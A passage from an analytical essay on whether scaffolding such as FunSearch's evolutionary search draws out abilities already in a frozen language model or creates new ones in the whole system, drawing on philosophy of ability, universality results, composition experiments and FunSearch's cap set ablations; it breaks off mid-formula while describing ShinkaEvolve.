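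It also matters whether the claim is made before or after the success. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, observes that once someone has surfed a wave, we have to admit that she was able to. Before she has done it, "I can surf that wave" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the outcome is within her control. This may be why people are tempted to say, after a discovery, that the model had the capability all along. On Mandelkern's view, the chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm is only 0.1%, the same as the chance that she will hit it. Similarly, if a run has a one in 20 chance of breaking the record, then before it starts there is only a one in 20 chance that the system is able to break the record on that run. A later success justifies saying that the system had the specific ability to break the record on that run, but it doesn't establish the general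 ability that people usually mean by a latent capability.

### Three ways to keep the demand for reliability

Defenders of the view can describe the capability at the level of a single step. The model may reliably write a sensible variation on a program, one that runs and packs the circles without overlaps, even though it doesn't reliably break records. This is a real general ability, and it would pass a suitable form of the behavioural test, because the model would make different edits if the task were to pack squares.

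Even here the description matters, because only one edit in fifty raises the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes Kenny's example of someone drawing from a pack of cards face down, who can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request or a black one on request. Similarly, the model has a 98% chance of making at least one improvement in 200 edits. It can reliably produce a batch that contains an improvement, but it can't reliably produce an improvement when asked for one. Something else has to find the good edit in the batch. If the capability is described as a step, we can therefore still say that the scaffold elicited the edits, but it remains open whether it elicited the discovery.

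Another reply is to lower the threshold for rare and valuable results. Harding and Sharadin already let the threshold depend on the capability, as people do in ordinary life. A baseball player who gets a hit in three of every ten attempts is a very good hitter. But if one success in a thousand is enough, Susie can hit bullseyes, and the view becomes much like pass@k with a large k. It would still improve on pass@k, because a program that guesses answers at random without reading the questions would get no credit. The value of a result is also a strange reason to lower the threshold, since offering a prize for a better packing doesn't give a model a new ability.

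A more principled threshold would compare the model with chance. If one in fifty of its edits improves the program, but only one in 100,000 random edits does, then most of its success must come from something it learned in training. That is a good reason to credit the model with some skill at improving programs, even though it usually fails. But having this skill and breaking one record doesn't mean it can break records reliably.

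The remaining reply is to credit the ability to something other than the model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create malware itself, and mathematicians might likewise be able to find better packings with a model that can't find them. Austin similarly suggested that saying a ship could have gone faster perhaps makes sense only because someone on board could have made it go faster.

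One could also credit the capability to the scaffolded system. This helps if the system breaks records on most nights, but if it succeeds on only one night in 20, it is unreliable too, and the problem of one-off success remains. Evaluators also disagree about the boundary between the model and the system. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, adopt Harding and Sharadin's idea of background conditions and include tools and query limits among them, so success with a tool can count towards what the model itself can do. Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, allow that a complex enough scaffold makes a new model.

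The philosopher Vihvelin distinguishes between narrow and wide abilities, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A narrow ability depends only on a thing's internal constitution, while a wide ability also depends on its surroundings. Two copies of a frozen model have the same narrow abilities, even if one runs inside a scaffold and the other answers a bare prompt, so any ability that only the scaffolded copy has is a wide one.

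## The view that the capability belongs to the whole system

On the fifth view, the frozen model never had the ability to break the packing record. The ability belongs to the model, the stored programs, the evaluator and the control loop together, so building the scaffold created it. People who hold this view can still accept that most of the cleverness came from the model.

### What counts as part of the model

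This view can draw on Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point perspective, the rule that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations counts as part of the model. A commercial chatbot combines the bare function from tokens to scores with a tokenizer, a decoding method, hidden instructions, content filters and sometimes plug-ins. Someone who tests it through a website can change only the prompt, so for that tester everything else is part of the model. The company's engineers rewrite the instructions and swap the filters, so for them the model includes much less. Harding and Sharadin use the bare function for their own purposes because researchers vary everything else, even the tokenizer.

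Their conclusion that a complex enough scaffold makes a new model doesn't quite follow from the rule, which depends on what stays constant, not on complexity. Engineers may change an elaborate scaffold every day and leave a one-line instruction alone for years. A better argument starts from the fact that Harding and Sharadin identify a model by the function it computes. When the output of one call goes into the next, the whole arrangement computes a different function from the one the weights compute in a single call.

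The rule is also awkward for experiments. To learn what a scaffold contributes, researchers have to change or remove it, and it then no longer counts as part of the model, even if it did while everyone was using it. That is tolerable if the boundary is only a convention, as Harding and Sharadin think, but a convention can't show that a scaffold creates a capability. Showing that requires reasons to think the whole system can do something the model can't.

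### What external memory adds

One such reason comes from the theory of computation. A language model reads a limited number of tokens at a time, so with greedy decoding it is a fixed function on a finite list of possible inputs. This makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. No finite automaton can, for example, check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite controller and an unlimited tape for storage. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program.

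Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked whether a loop around a model is merely useful or "fundamentally expands" what it can compute. He connected a frozen Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that stores values under names. In each cycle, a control program fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in stored values and calls the model. The program then saves the values the reply assigns, including which prompt comes next.

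Schuurmans wrote 15 prompts to represent the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine with two tape symbols. The machine has 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 cases. The model gave the right output in all 29. Because its decoding was deterministic, checking these cases was enough to prove that the model could run any program if its memory were unlimited.

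This is a real difference between the system and the model, since a better prompt can't remove the limit on how much the model reads. Even so, Schuurmans writes that external memory can "elicit" universal behaviour, and that language models are already universal provided they have such a memory. Both camps can therefore accept the theorem.

A table could have done the model's part, as in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, and here it would have needed only 29 entries. Schuurmans limited the outside parsers to work that a finite automaton can do, so that the universality wouldn't come from them. But a Turing machine is just a finite automaton with unlimited memory. The proof shows how much memory adds to any system that follows rules reliably, and has little to do with language models in particular.

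Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, thought the parsers had weakened the earlier result, and they used neither parsers nor a separate memory. They added each output to the end of a growing string and moved the model's window along it, so the string served as the memory. With one system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system, the kind of simple computer that Lewandowski and colleagues later ran on a Llama model. Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it, can be universal under the same decoding method, although nobody would expect such a table to write a packing program.

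A system that can compute more in principle may also be far too slow to use. In the 2024 construction, moving the simulated machine one place to the right on a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, or about a billion for 1,000 symbols. The simulation also has to be free of errors, but Schuurmans found the behaviour in his 2023 experiment brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable results from "if, then, else" instructions, so he used only "if, then".

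Models often fail for reasons other than a lack of memory. A 200-token packing program fits easily into a window of 4,096 tokens, so a model that can't write a good one is limited by something else. Memory may still help a scaffold by keeping good programs for later prompts, but only an experiment can show how much.

### Component skills and whole solutions

The argument from composition is closer to what scaffolds do. A model may have every skill a solution requires and still be unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. If a scaffold combines the skills, it seems to add an ability.

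Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, measures the skills and their combination separately. Full-solution support is whether the model can produce a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, which Qu estimates with pass@k. Atomic primitive coverage is whether the model can carry out each step when a prompt names the step and supplies the intermediate result. If the model succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, then

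coverage = min(q₁, …, qₘ),

because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

Qu uses these measures to predict what reinforcement learning can do for a model:

- **Amplification:** the model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, so training only has to make them more frequent.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the skills but rarely or never combines them into a solution.
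- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least some of the skills and probably has to learn them first.

If a model solves whole problems but fails tests of the component skills, Qu suspects that the tests are faulty. The boundaries between the regimes depend on thresholds that the researcher picks, so choosing k is still difficult.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning, where "combinations" are worked examples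 that use both operations:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

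The models trained on F and G carried out each operation almost perfectly, yet none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then helped only Gemma. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, so there was something to reward.

These results strongly suggest that having the parts isn't enough, at least for small models on an artificial task. They give less support to the measure of component skills. The models trained on F and 300 combinations scored about zero on G alone, although they used G correctly inside some complete solutions. A test of isolated skills can therefore miss a skill that the model has. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

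Yuan, Chen and colleagues had earlier argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They invented meaningless names for 25 string functions, such as one that removes vowels, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply them from the names alone. They then trained it further on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

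Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on three nested functions stayed near zero. When the training included pairs, accuracy rose to about 30% on three nested functions and to 15% on four. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs never raised accuracy on three functions above 2.6%.

Before the training on pairs, the model ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining failures were errors in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, where accuracy on problems with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%, but a model that hadn't learned the game's basic skills didn't improve.

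In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no such gain. Their model had the component skills for a kind of modular arithmetic, but reinforcement learning didn't teach it to chain problems together unless it had first seen chains of two. They note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, and Qu's findings suggest an explanation. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many of the two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successful attempts to reinforce. Solving deeper combinations was still a large improvement, but a less dramatic one than learning composition from nothing.

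### When the scaffold does the composing

All of these experiments change the model's weights, so they don't directly show what a scaffold can do for a frozen model. But a scaffold for Qu's task would take only a few lines of code. It would read the list of operations, prompt the model to apply the first one, put the result into the next prompt, and repeat for the rest of the list. Since the models trained on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, this scaffold should solve nearly all of the problems they failed in 9,600 attempts each.

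By the same reasoning, if a model applies each of Yuan and colleagues' functions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a scaffold that makes one call per function would solve 0.9³, or about 73%, of the three-function problems. This rough estimate is more than double the rate achieved with reinforcement learning. The true figure might be lower, because some functions lengthen the string and make the next step harder.

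The scaffold's loop can combine the steps on its first run, whereas reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. So if reinforcement learning fails to teach a combination, that is no evidence that a scaffold would fail too. But after training, Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions by itself and use the skill on another task. A frozen model fails again as soon as someone removes the loop, as one would expect if the ability belonged to the system.

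The model could already do the work on the strings, but it failed because it couldn't carry out the steps in order, which the loop made possible. A defender of the elicitation view could credit the model with all the work because the loop contains nothing specific to strings, but that would overlook the ordering the loop supplied.

A stronger reply is that Qu's problems state the order of the operations, so the loop had almost nothing to work out. In most interesting problems, deciding what to do next is much of the difficulty. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about agents that use tools, for which coordinating the calls is harder than making each one. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that when models learn a combined task from examples in a prompt, matching the right skill to each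 step is crucial.

Whether the scaffold adds an ability therefore depends on where the order of the steps comes from. If the model writes a good plan when prompted for one, planning was already one of its skills, and the elicitation view looks right. If a programmer wrote the plan, the programmer supplied the missing part. In the packing example, neither the model nor the programmer could have specified in advance which sequence of edits leads to the record. The model repeatedly proposes edits and the evaluator selects among them until they reach that sequence. The system view is most persuasive in this case.

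### The objection from pencil and paper

The main objection is that the view leads to absurd conclusions. A mathematician who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head can do it on paper. If every test she has ever taken allowed paper, the fixed-point rule would make the paper part of her, and giving her paper for the first time would have created a new mathematician.

The view also makes abilities too easy to acquire. A language model connected to a chess engine forms a system that plays superb chess, but so does a brick taped to a laptop running a chess engine. Both systems can play chess, but this is no evidence of what the model or the brick can do.

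One could reply that the rule applies only to models, because software has no body to mark its boundary, so someone has to choose where a model ends. Harding and Sharadin do treat people differently. They think it is easy to say what belongs to Kevin, their judge of Ming vases, and they count the lighting and whether he can pick up the vases as background conditions. But frozen weights already have a fairly natural boundary, since they are a fixed set of numbers that a company can copy into many products. The question of what those weights could already do is therefore clear, and including the scaffold in the definition of "model" replaces it with a different question.

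A more convincing view is that abilities do depend on equipment, but that this doesn't make them trivial. When the mathematician multiplies on paper, the paper stores her intermediate digits, but she supplies the method and does every step. A calculator gives her the product, and a colleague might hand her a finished proof. She can get the result in every case, but her own contribution ranges from nearly everything to nothing. For a scaffold, the useful question is likewise how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold's parts.

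### How the gain divides

Ablations work well for measuring what optional parts contribute, but less well for a model and an evaluator that are both necessary. Removing either one eliminates the whole result, so each appears to be responsible for 100% of it.

Swapping components is more informative. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of a set of problems with a simple scaffold and 30% with an elaborate one, while a strong model solves 40% and 90%. The elaborate scaffold adds 20 percentage points to the weak model's score and 50 to the strong model's. Upgrading both the weak model and the simple scaffold adds 80 points. Upgrading only the model would add 30 and upgrading only the scaffold would add 20, so the remaining 30 depend on combining the two upgrades.

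The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages each upgrade's contribution over the possible orders of making the upgrades. It assigns 45 points to the model and 35 to the scaffold, splitting the shared 30 equally. This is a fair convention for dividing credit, but it doesn't show that half of the joint gain was latent in the model.

How much of the variation in performance the model or the scaffold explains also depends on which models and scaffolds researchers compare. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation than the choice of model, but that result depends on the 18 models on their leaderboard. Adding much weaker models would probably make the choice of model explain more.

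For a search, the most informative swaps replace a part with a simple substitute, such as random edits in place of the model's or random choices in place of the evaluator's. This approach also helps in interpreting FunSearch's ablations. In the packing example, the model needs about 5,000 edits to find the 100 improvements that lead to the record. If one in 100,000 random edits is an improvement, a search without the model needs about 10 million edits, which may be feasible if scoring is quick. With the model but without the evaluator, the search has practically no chance of reaching the record, as the earlier calculation showed.

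On these figures, the search would take 2,000 times as long without the model and would be impossible without the evaluator. But the calculation assumes that random edits can find every improvement. If even one improvement requires several coordinated changes to the program, random edits might never find it, in which case the model would be necessary too. Finding out requires running the search with random edits in place of the model.

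Qu proposes another test, the handoff curve, but reports no results from it. A researcher gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and records H(t), how often the model completes the rest. The composition gap, H(t) − H(0), is the improvement over working alone. If a model never solves a four-step problem alone, succeeds 1% of the time after receiving one step and 80% after receiving two, then the second step is the one it can't find.

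This test requires a known solution, so it can only be run after a discovery, when the scaffold's stored programs provide one. Researchers could restart the frozen model from each program on the path to the packing record and measure how often it reaches the record without further selection. If it almost never reached the record except from the last few programs, the evaluator's earlier selections did something the model couldn't do alone.

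## How FunSearch works and what its ablations show

FunSearch is a real system that works much like the imaginary packing scaffold in the earlier examples. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced it in December 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They paired a frozen model with an evaluator and broke records in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

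FunSearch is old by now, but it is still a useful test case because the model's weights never changed and the team published experiments in which they removed or replaced most of the system's parts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a successor, AlphaEvolve, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that AI has since solved some important open problems autonomously.

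### The cap set problem

A vector here is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. To add vectors, we add the numbers in each position and keep only the remainder after dividing by 3, so 2 + 2 gives 1. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to all zeros. Three vectors add up to all zeros exactly when their entries in each position are either all the same or all different. On a grid, such vectors lie on a line, which may wrap around from one edge to the opposite one.

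With n = 2, the nine vectors form a 3-by-3 grid. The vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a cap set. They contain only 0s and 1s, so three entries in any position can never all differ, and three vectors that add up to zeros must be identical. Adding any fifth vector completes a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1), and (0,2) lies on one with (0,0) and (0,1).

Taking every vector without a 2 gives a cap set of 2ⁿ vectors in any dimension n, but larger ones exist from dimension 3 upwards. In dimension 6 this recipe gives 64 vectors, while the largest cap set has 112. Mathematicians don't know the largest possible size in any dimension above 6. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 vectors and roughly 10^760 combinations, far too many for a computer to try. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in that dimension had 496 vectors.

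Checking a proposed cap set is much easier than finding a large one. Any two vectors determine the one vector that would complete their line. For a set of 512 vectors, a computer only has to confirm for each of the 130,816 pairs that this third vector is not in the set.

### The parts that people wrote

The team wrote a short Python program with three main parts. The skeleton builds a cap set by going through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adding each one unless it would complete a line. The evaluator returns the size of the finished set. The priority function takes a vector and returns its priority as a number, and it is the only part the model may rewrite.

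With this skeleton, a bad priority function still produces a valid cap set, though a small one. Almost any working code therefore earns a score, and the search can build on slight improvements. The pass/fail reward for the Manufactoria puzzles did not reflect slight improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the score has many levels, and they exclude theorem proving for this reason.

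The human-written skeleton also contributes to the result. The starting priority function returns 0 for every vector, so the skeleton goes through them in numerical order and keeps exactly those that contain no 2s. In dimension 8, these form a cap set of size 256. The skeleton therefore reaches half the record size before the model contributes anything, though the other half is much harder to get.

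Oddly, the priority function rates each vector in advance, without knowing which ones are already in the set. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, compare this to a chess engine that ranks every possible move before the game and then always plays the highest-ranked legal one. Such an engine would play terribly, but when the original team tried functions for cap sets that took the current set into account, they got no better results.

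### One round of the search

FunSearch keeps the working priority functions in a database with ten separate populations, called islands. Each island starts with a copy of the same trivial function. One round goes as follows:

1. The scaffold picks an island at random and takes two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both programs into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first as version 0 and the other as version 1. The prompt ends with the heading of version 2, a comment calling it an improved version of version 1, and no code.
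3. The model writes the missing code. It does this four times for each prompt, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.95.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with each new function and measures the result. It discards programs that crash, take too long (more than 30 seconds for cap sets) or return something invalid.
5. The scaffold stores the remaining programs, with their scores, on the island that supplied the prompt.

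FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 further trained on code. The team chose a fast model over a better but slower one because the search needs around a million samples or more.

The scaffold strongly favours high-scoring programs. It groups programs that have the same scores on every test input, then samples a group using a softmax over the groups' scores. The temperature falls from 0.1 towards zero as programs accumulate on the island, and resets to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. Even at 0.1, a one-point higher score makes a group about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so nearly every prompt contains some of the island's best programs.

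Such strong selection can stall the search if every prompt contains variations on one program that no small change improves. The islands reduce this risk because they develop separately. Every four hours, the scaffold clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from one of the other five.

### What the search found

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets. In dimension 8 it found one with 512 vectors, 16 more than the previous record. Nobody had published a cap set of that size, so the model can't have copied it from its training data. Mathematicians had built the earlier record set by combining cap sets from lower dimensions in a complicated way, and the skeleton contained no such method.

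Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, about 24 runs would give an even chance of reaching it at least once. FunSearch was much more reliable at online bin packing, which means packing items into as few bins as possible when each item has to be placed as it arrives. All ten runs on one kind of bin-packing problem produced a better rule than the two standard ones.

The program that produced the 512 vectors is a few dozen lines long and looks rather arbitrary. For example, it multiplies a vector's priority by 1.5 if the vector's second entry equals its last. The researchers studied the code and the set together and worked out an explicit construction that combines four groups of 128 vectors. They noticed that this construction resembles the Hill cap, the 112-vector set that is the largest possible in dimension 6.

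### The symmetry that people noticed

Mathematicians care more about how fast cap sets grow with dimension than about their size in any one dimension. If the largest cap set in a high dimension n has roughly Cⁿ vectors, C is called the capacity. The recipe without 2s shows that C is at least 2, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is at most 2.756. A cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 shows only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is below the already known lower bound of 2.2180.

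Better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Each vector in an admissible set has n entries, exactly w of them nonzero. No two vectors have their nonzero entries in the same set of positions, so an admissible set can have at most C(n, w) vectors, the number of ways to choose w positions from n. Every three vectors must also meet a further condition. An admissible set with the full C(n, w) vectors is called I(n,w).

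FunSearch found an I(12,7) admissible set, which raised the bound slightly, to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it used only the remainder of each entry's position when divided by 4. This put positions 0, 4 and 8 in one group and the other nine positions in three more groups of three. Rotating the entries within a group left a vector's priority unchanged. The researchers checked the admissible set and found that these rotations left it unchanged too. To make the pattern easier to see, they had run FunSearch again with a slightly different score that rewarded priority functions for describing the set more tightly.

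The researchers guessed that larger sets with this symmetry existed, and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. For I(15,10), the priority function now had to rank 2,432 candidates instead of about 3.1 million, and the skeleton filled in the rest by rotation. FunSearch found the full set of 3,003 vectors, which raised the lower bound to 2.2194. A partial set in dimension 24 then raised it to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, though the lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

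FunSearch did not find I(15,10) without the symmetry, so the human contribution was essential to the later results. But people got the idea from a program that the search had produced. Fewer than 1% of full I(12,7) sets are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that this happened because symmetric sets need less code to describe and because a model trained on human programs tends to write code with similar traits. Nobody has determined how much each contributes. *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement of the system (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), presents the episode as an example of people and the system working together.

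The team also compared FunSearch with a conventional solver, running 1,024 parallel copies for at least 50 hours each. On its own, the solver found I(9,5) but none of the four larger sets they tried. With extra constraints that a mathematician had devised by hand, the largest set it found was I(11,7). This is good evidence that FunSearch was better at finding I(12,7). It is weaker evidence about I(15,10), because the team reported no test in which the solver was also given the new symmetry.

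### Removing one part at a time

In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the team reported ablations on I(15,10). They ran each version five times, for up to about 2.5 million programs per run. The table also includes the versions in which they replaced the model:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system, with Codey | 2 of 5 |
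| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| Initial prompt only | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a model | 0 of 5 |

All of these versions searched only for symmetric sets, so the experiments measure what each part adds once people have already narrowed the problem.

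The counts alone are weak evidence, because if the full system's true success rate is two in five, an equally good version would still fail all five runs about 8% of the time. The average size of the best set found in each run is more informative. The full system did best by that measure, and removing either the skeleton or the evolution of prompts lowered the average most. With one island, the search still found large sets. The version with one program per prompt did nearly as well on this task but was less successful than the full system on cap sets in dimension 8.

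The version with only the initial prompt matters most for the dispute about elicitation. Its scaffold never puts a new program back into a prompt. It prompts the model millions of times to improve the same trivial function, and the evaluator picks out the best answer. About 12.5 million samples produced no full set, which puts the chance of success per sample below about 1 in 4 million with 95% confidence. However, the full system succeeded only twice in a similar number of programs, so the evidence for evolution comes from the average scores. The result also covers only one task and one model, and a comparison at equal compute needs more than equal numbers of programs, as discussed below.

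Even in the version without the skeleton, human-written code did part of the task. The model wrote code that output the whole list of vectors in order, instead of a function that rated one vector at a time. The team's code then built the admissible set greedily from that list, leaving out any vector that broke the rules. The ablation therefore shows that having the model write only the rating function helped a lot, but it doesn't measure everything the human-written code contributed.

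With StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, the search never found the full set, but it found sets large enough to improve on the capacity bound that mathematicians had before FunSearch. The team took this as evidence that the exact choice of model matters little as long as the model has had enough training on code, though two models are limited evidence for that.

### Random mutations in place of the model

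To test whether the search needed a language model, the team replaced the model with random code edits and kept the rest of FunSearch the same. Each mutation inserted a new variable at a random place and set it to the result of a random operation, such as adding two existing variables or taking the square root of one. A mutation could also delete or change existing operations.

The random version levelled off, and even after more than 50 million programs, no run got closer than 240 vectors to the full set of 3,003. This was still better than the team had expected. The starting function falls 1,161 vectors short, so the skeleton and the selection process could close up to 79% of that gap without a language model. This scaffold clearly accounts for part of FunSearch's results.

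The search still needed the model to get further than these mutations could take it. The team had tried to design the mutations so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding more operations that they would have had to add by hand. A language model can already write such code, so this work does not have to be repeated for each new problem.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model's knowledge, because the random search may have levelled off for lack of the right operations. The team's list of operations includes arithmetic and common array functions but no comparisons or conditional statements, while one published program that builds the full I(15,10) consists mostly of conditional statements comparing nearby entries. The random search's mutations may have been unable to write such programs. A richer set of mutations might get further,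 or it might fail because it would have a larger number of useless programs to search through.

### Davis's critique

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) describes FunSearch as a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, in which the model only supplies the variations. The model repeatedly receives two priority functions and writes another in the same style, without any information about the problem or how the system will use its code. All the guidance towards a large cap set comes from the surrounding algorithm.

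Davis concludes that FunSearch's success "indicates nothing about the LLM's knowledge of mathematics or reasoning abilities", because the system never uses either. He argues that even an AI of superhuman mathematical ability, put in Codey's place, would have no chance to use that ability, since it wouldn't know that its work had anything to do with cap sets. He also gives Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, 99.99% of the credit for noticing the symmetry and for what followed from it. In its own accounts, the team says only that "we" noticed it.

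Part of Davis's description is wrong. The sample prompt Romera-Paredes and colleagues published opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and another comment describes the function's output as the priority for adding an element to the cap set. A superhuman mathematician could probably work out the task from that. Davis is right that the prompt leaves out the skeleton and the evaluator, so the model isn't shown how the set is built or scored. His description fits the admissible sets task better. The program for that task opens by mentioning "symmetric admissible sets", a term the team had just invented, and the description of the priority function refers only to "the set".

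FunSearch's developers largely agree with him on the main point. They wrote that the model probably "does not use much context about the problem" and is best seen as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the models they used were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the subject. He considered the creativity "a product of hill climbing in the code space", meaning the system kept making small changes and building on those that raised the score.

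Davis also obtained figures from the team for FunSearch's best run on I(15,10):

| Calls to the model | Size of the best set | Vectors missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,842 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 2,535 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 2,928 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 3,003 | 0 |

The search closed 60% of the gap in the first 840 calls and used 95% of its calls on the last 75 vectors. By Davis's reading of the published graph, random mutations needed more than a million programs to get within 800 vectors of the full set. The model got well past that point in 840 calls, so it was over a thousand times as fast at this stage. By 88,548 calls it was much closer to the full set than the random version got in 50 million programs. This is the model's best run, and its other runs were slower, but the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of run.

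These figures strongly suggest that the model was more than a source of random variation. Its edits were far better than random ones, and that advantage could only have come from the weights. Davis doesn't deny this, and calls the difference in early speed enormous. His claim is about mathematics, and a model could have this advantage just from knowing what sensible Python looks like. But the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. Writing a useful priority function can involve comparing neighbouring entries, taking remainders and treating positions symmetrically, which are all both ordinary programming and simple mathematics. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Davis's, namely that FunSearch didn't require the model to know anything advanced about cap sets.

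Later experiments on the choice of model also fit that conclusion. Ellenberg and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch and gave seven newer models eight short runs each on cap sets in dimension 8. They found little connection between a model's price and its results. GPT-4o, at $20 a run, found a cap set of size 397 at best, while two small models that cost less than a dollar a run each reached 448. Price is only a rough guide to mathematical ability, and longer runs on a larger budget might have separated the models. Still, if mathematical knowledge had been the main limit on the search, we would expect the more capable models to do clearly better. Ellenberg and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have seen the published program for the cap set of size 512 in training, but none came close to that size.

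*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, treats successes like FunSearch's as refinements of brute-force search, in which a computer generates candidates and tests each one. FunSearch does generate and test candidates, and it needs a problem whose answers are easy to check. But the random version also did this, with the same evaluator and over 20 times as many programs as the best run with Codey, and it still fell short because its candidates were worse.

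A more direct test of Davis's claim would be to remove every mention of cap sets from the prompt and see whether the search gets worse. If it did, the model must have been using something it knew about the problem. The published ablations don't include this test.

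## Whether evolutionary search beats independent sampling at equal cost

Evolutionary search builds on earlier programs, while independent sampling draws many answers to the same prompt and keeps the best. Suppose both methods use the same frozen model, evaluator and budget. If independent sampling does as well, evolutionary search added little, which supports the claim that scaffolding only elicits abilities the model already has. If evolutionary search does much better, the stored programs and repeated selection added something that spending the same budget on independent samples did not. Even then, the model might have the ability in the weak sense that a vastly larger number of samples would reveal it.

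When FunSearch's developers tested a version that used only the initial prompt, they matched the number of programs but not the cost. Companies charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so generating a program costs more when the prompt includes earlier programs. In 2026, two teams compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at equal cost, using newer models and FunSearch's successors.

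### AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

The best-known successor is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which runs the same kind of loop with Gemini models. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems. Google has kept AlphaEvolve's code closed, so outside researchers mostly test similar open-source systems.

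ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is one of these. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, wanted to reduce the number of programs that a search needs. Their system chooses which stored program to edit next with a probability proportional to

weight = σ(λ(score − median score)) / (1 + number of offspring),

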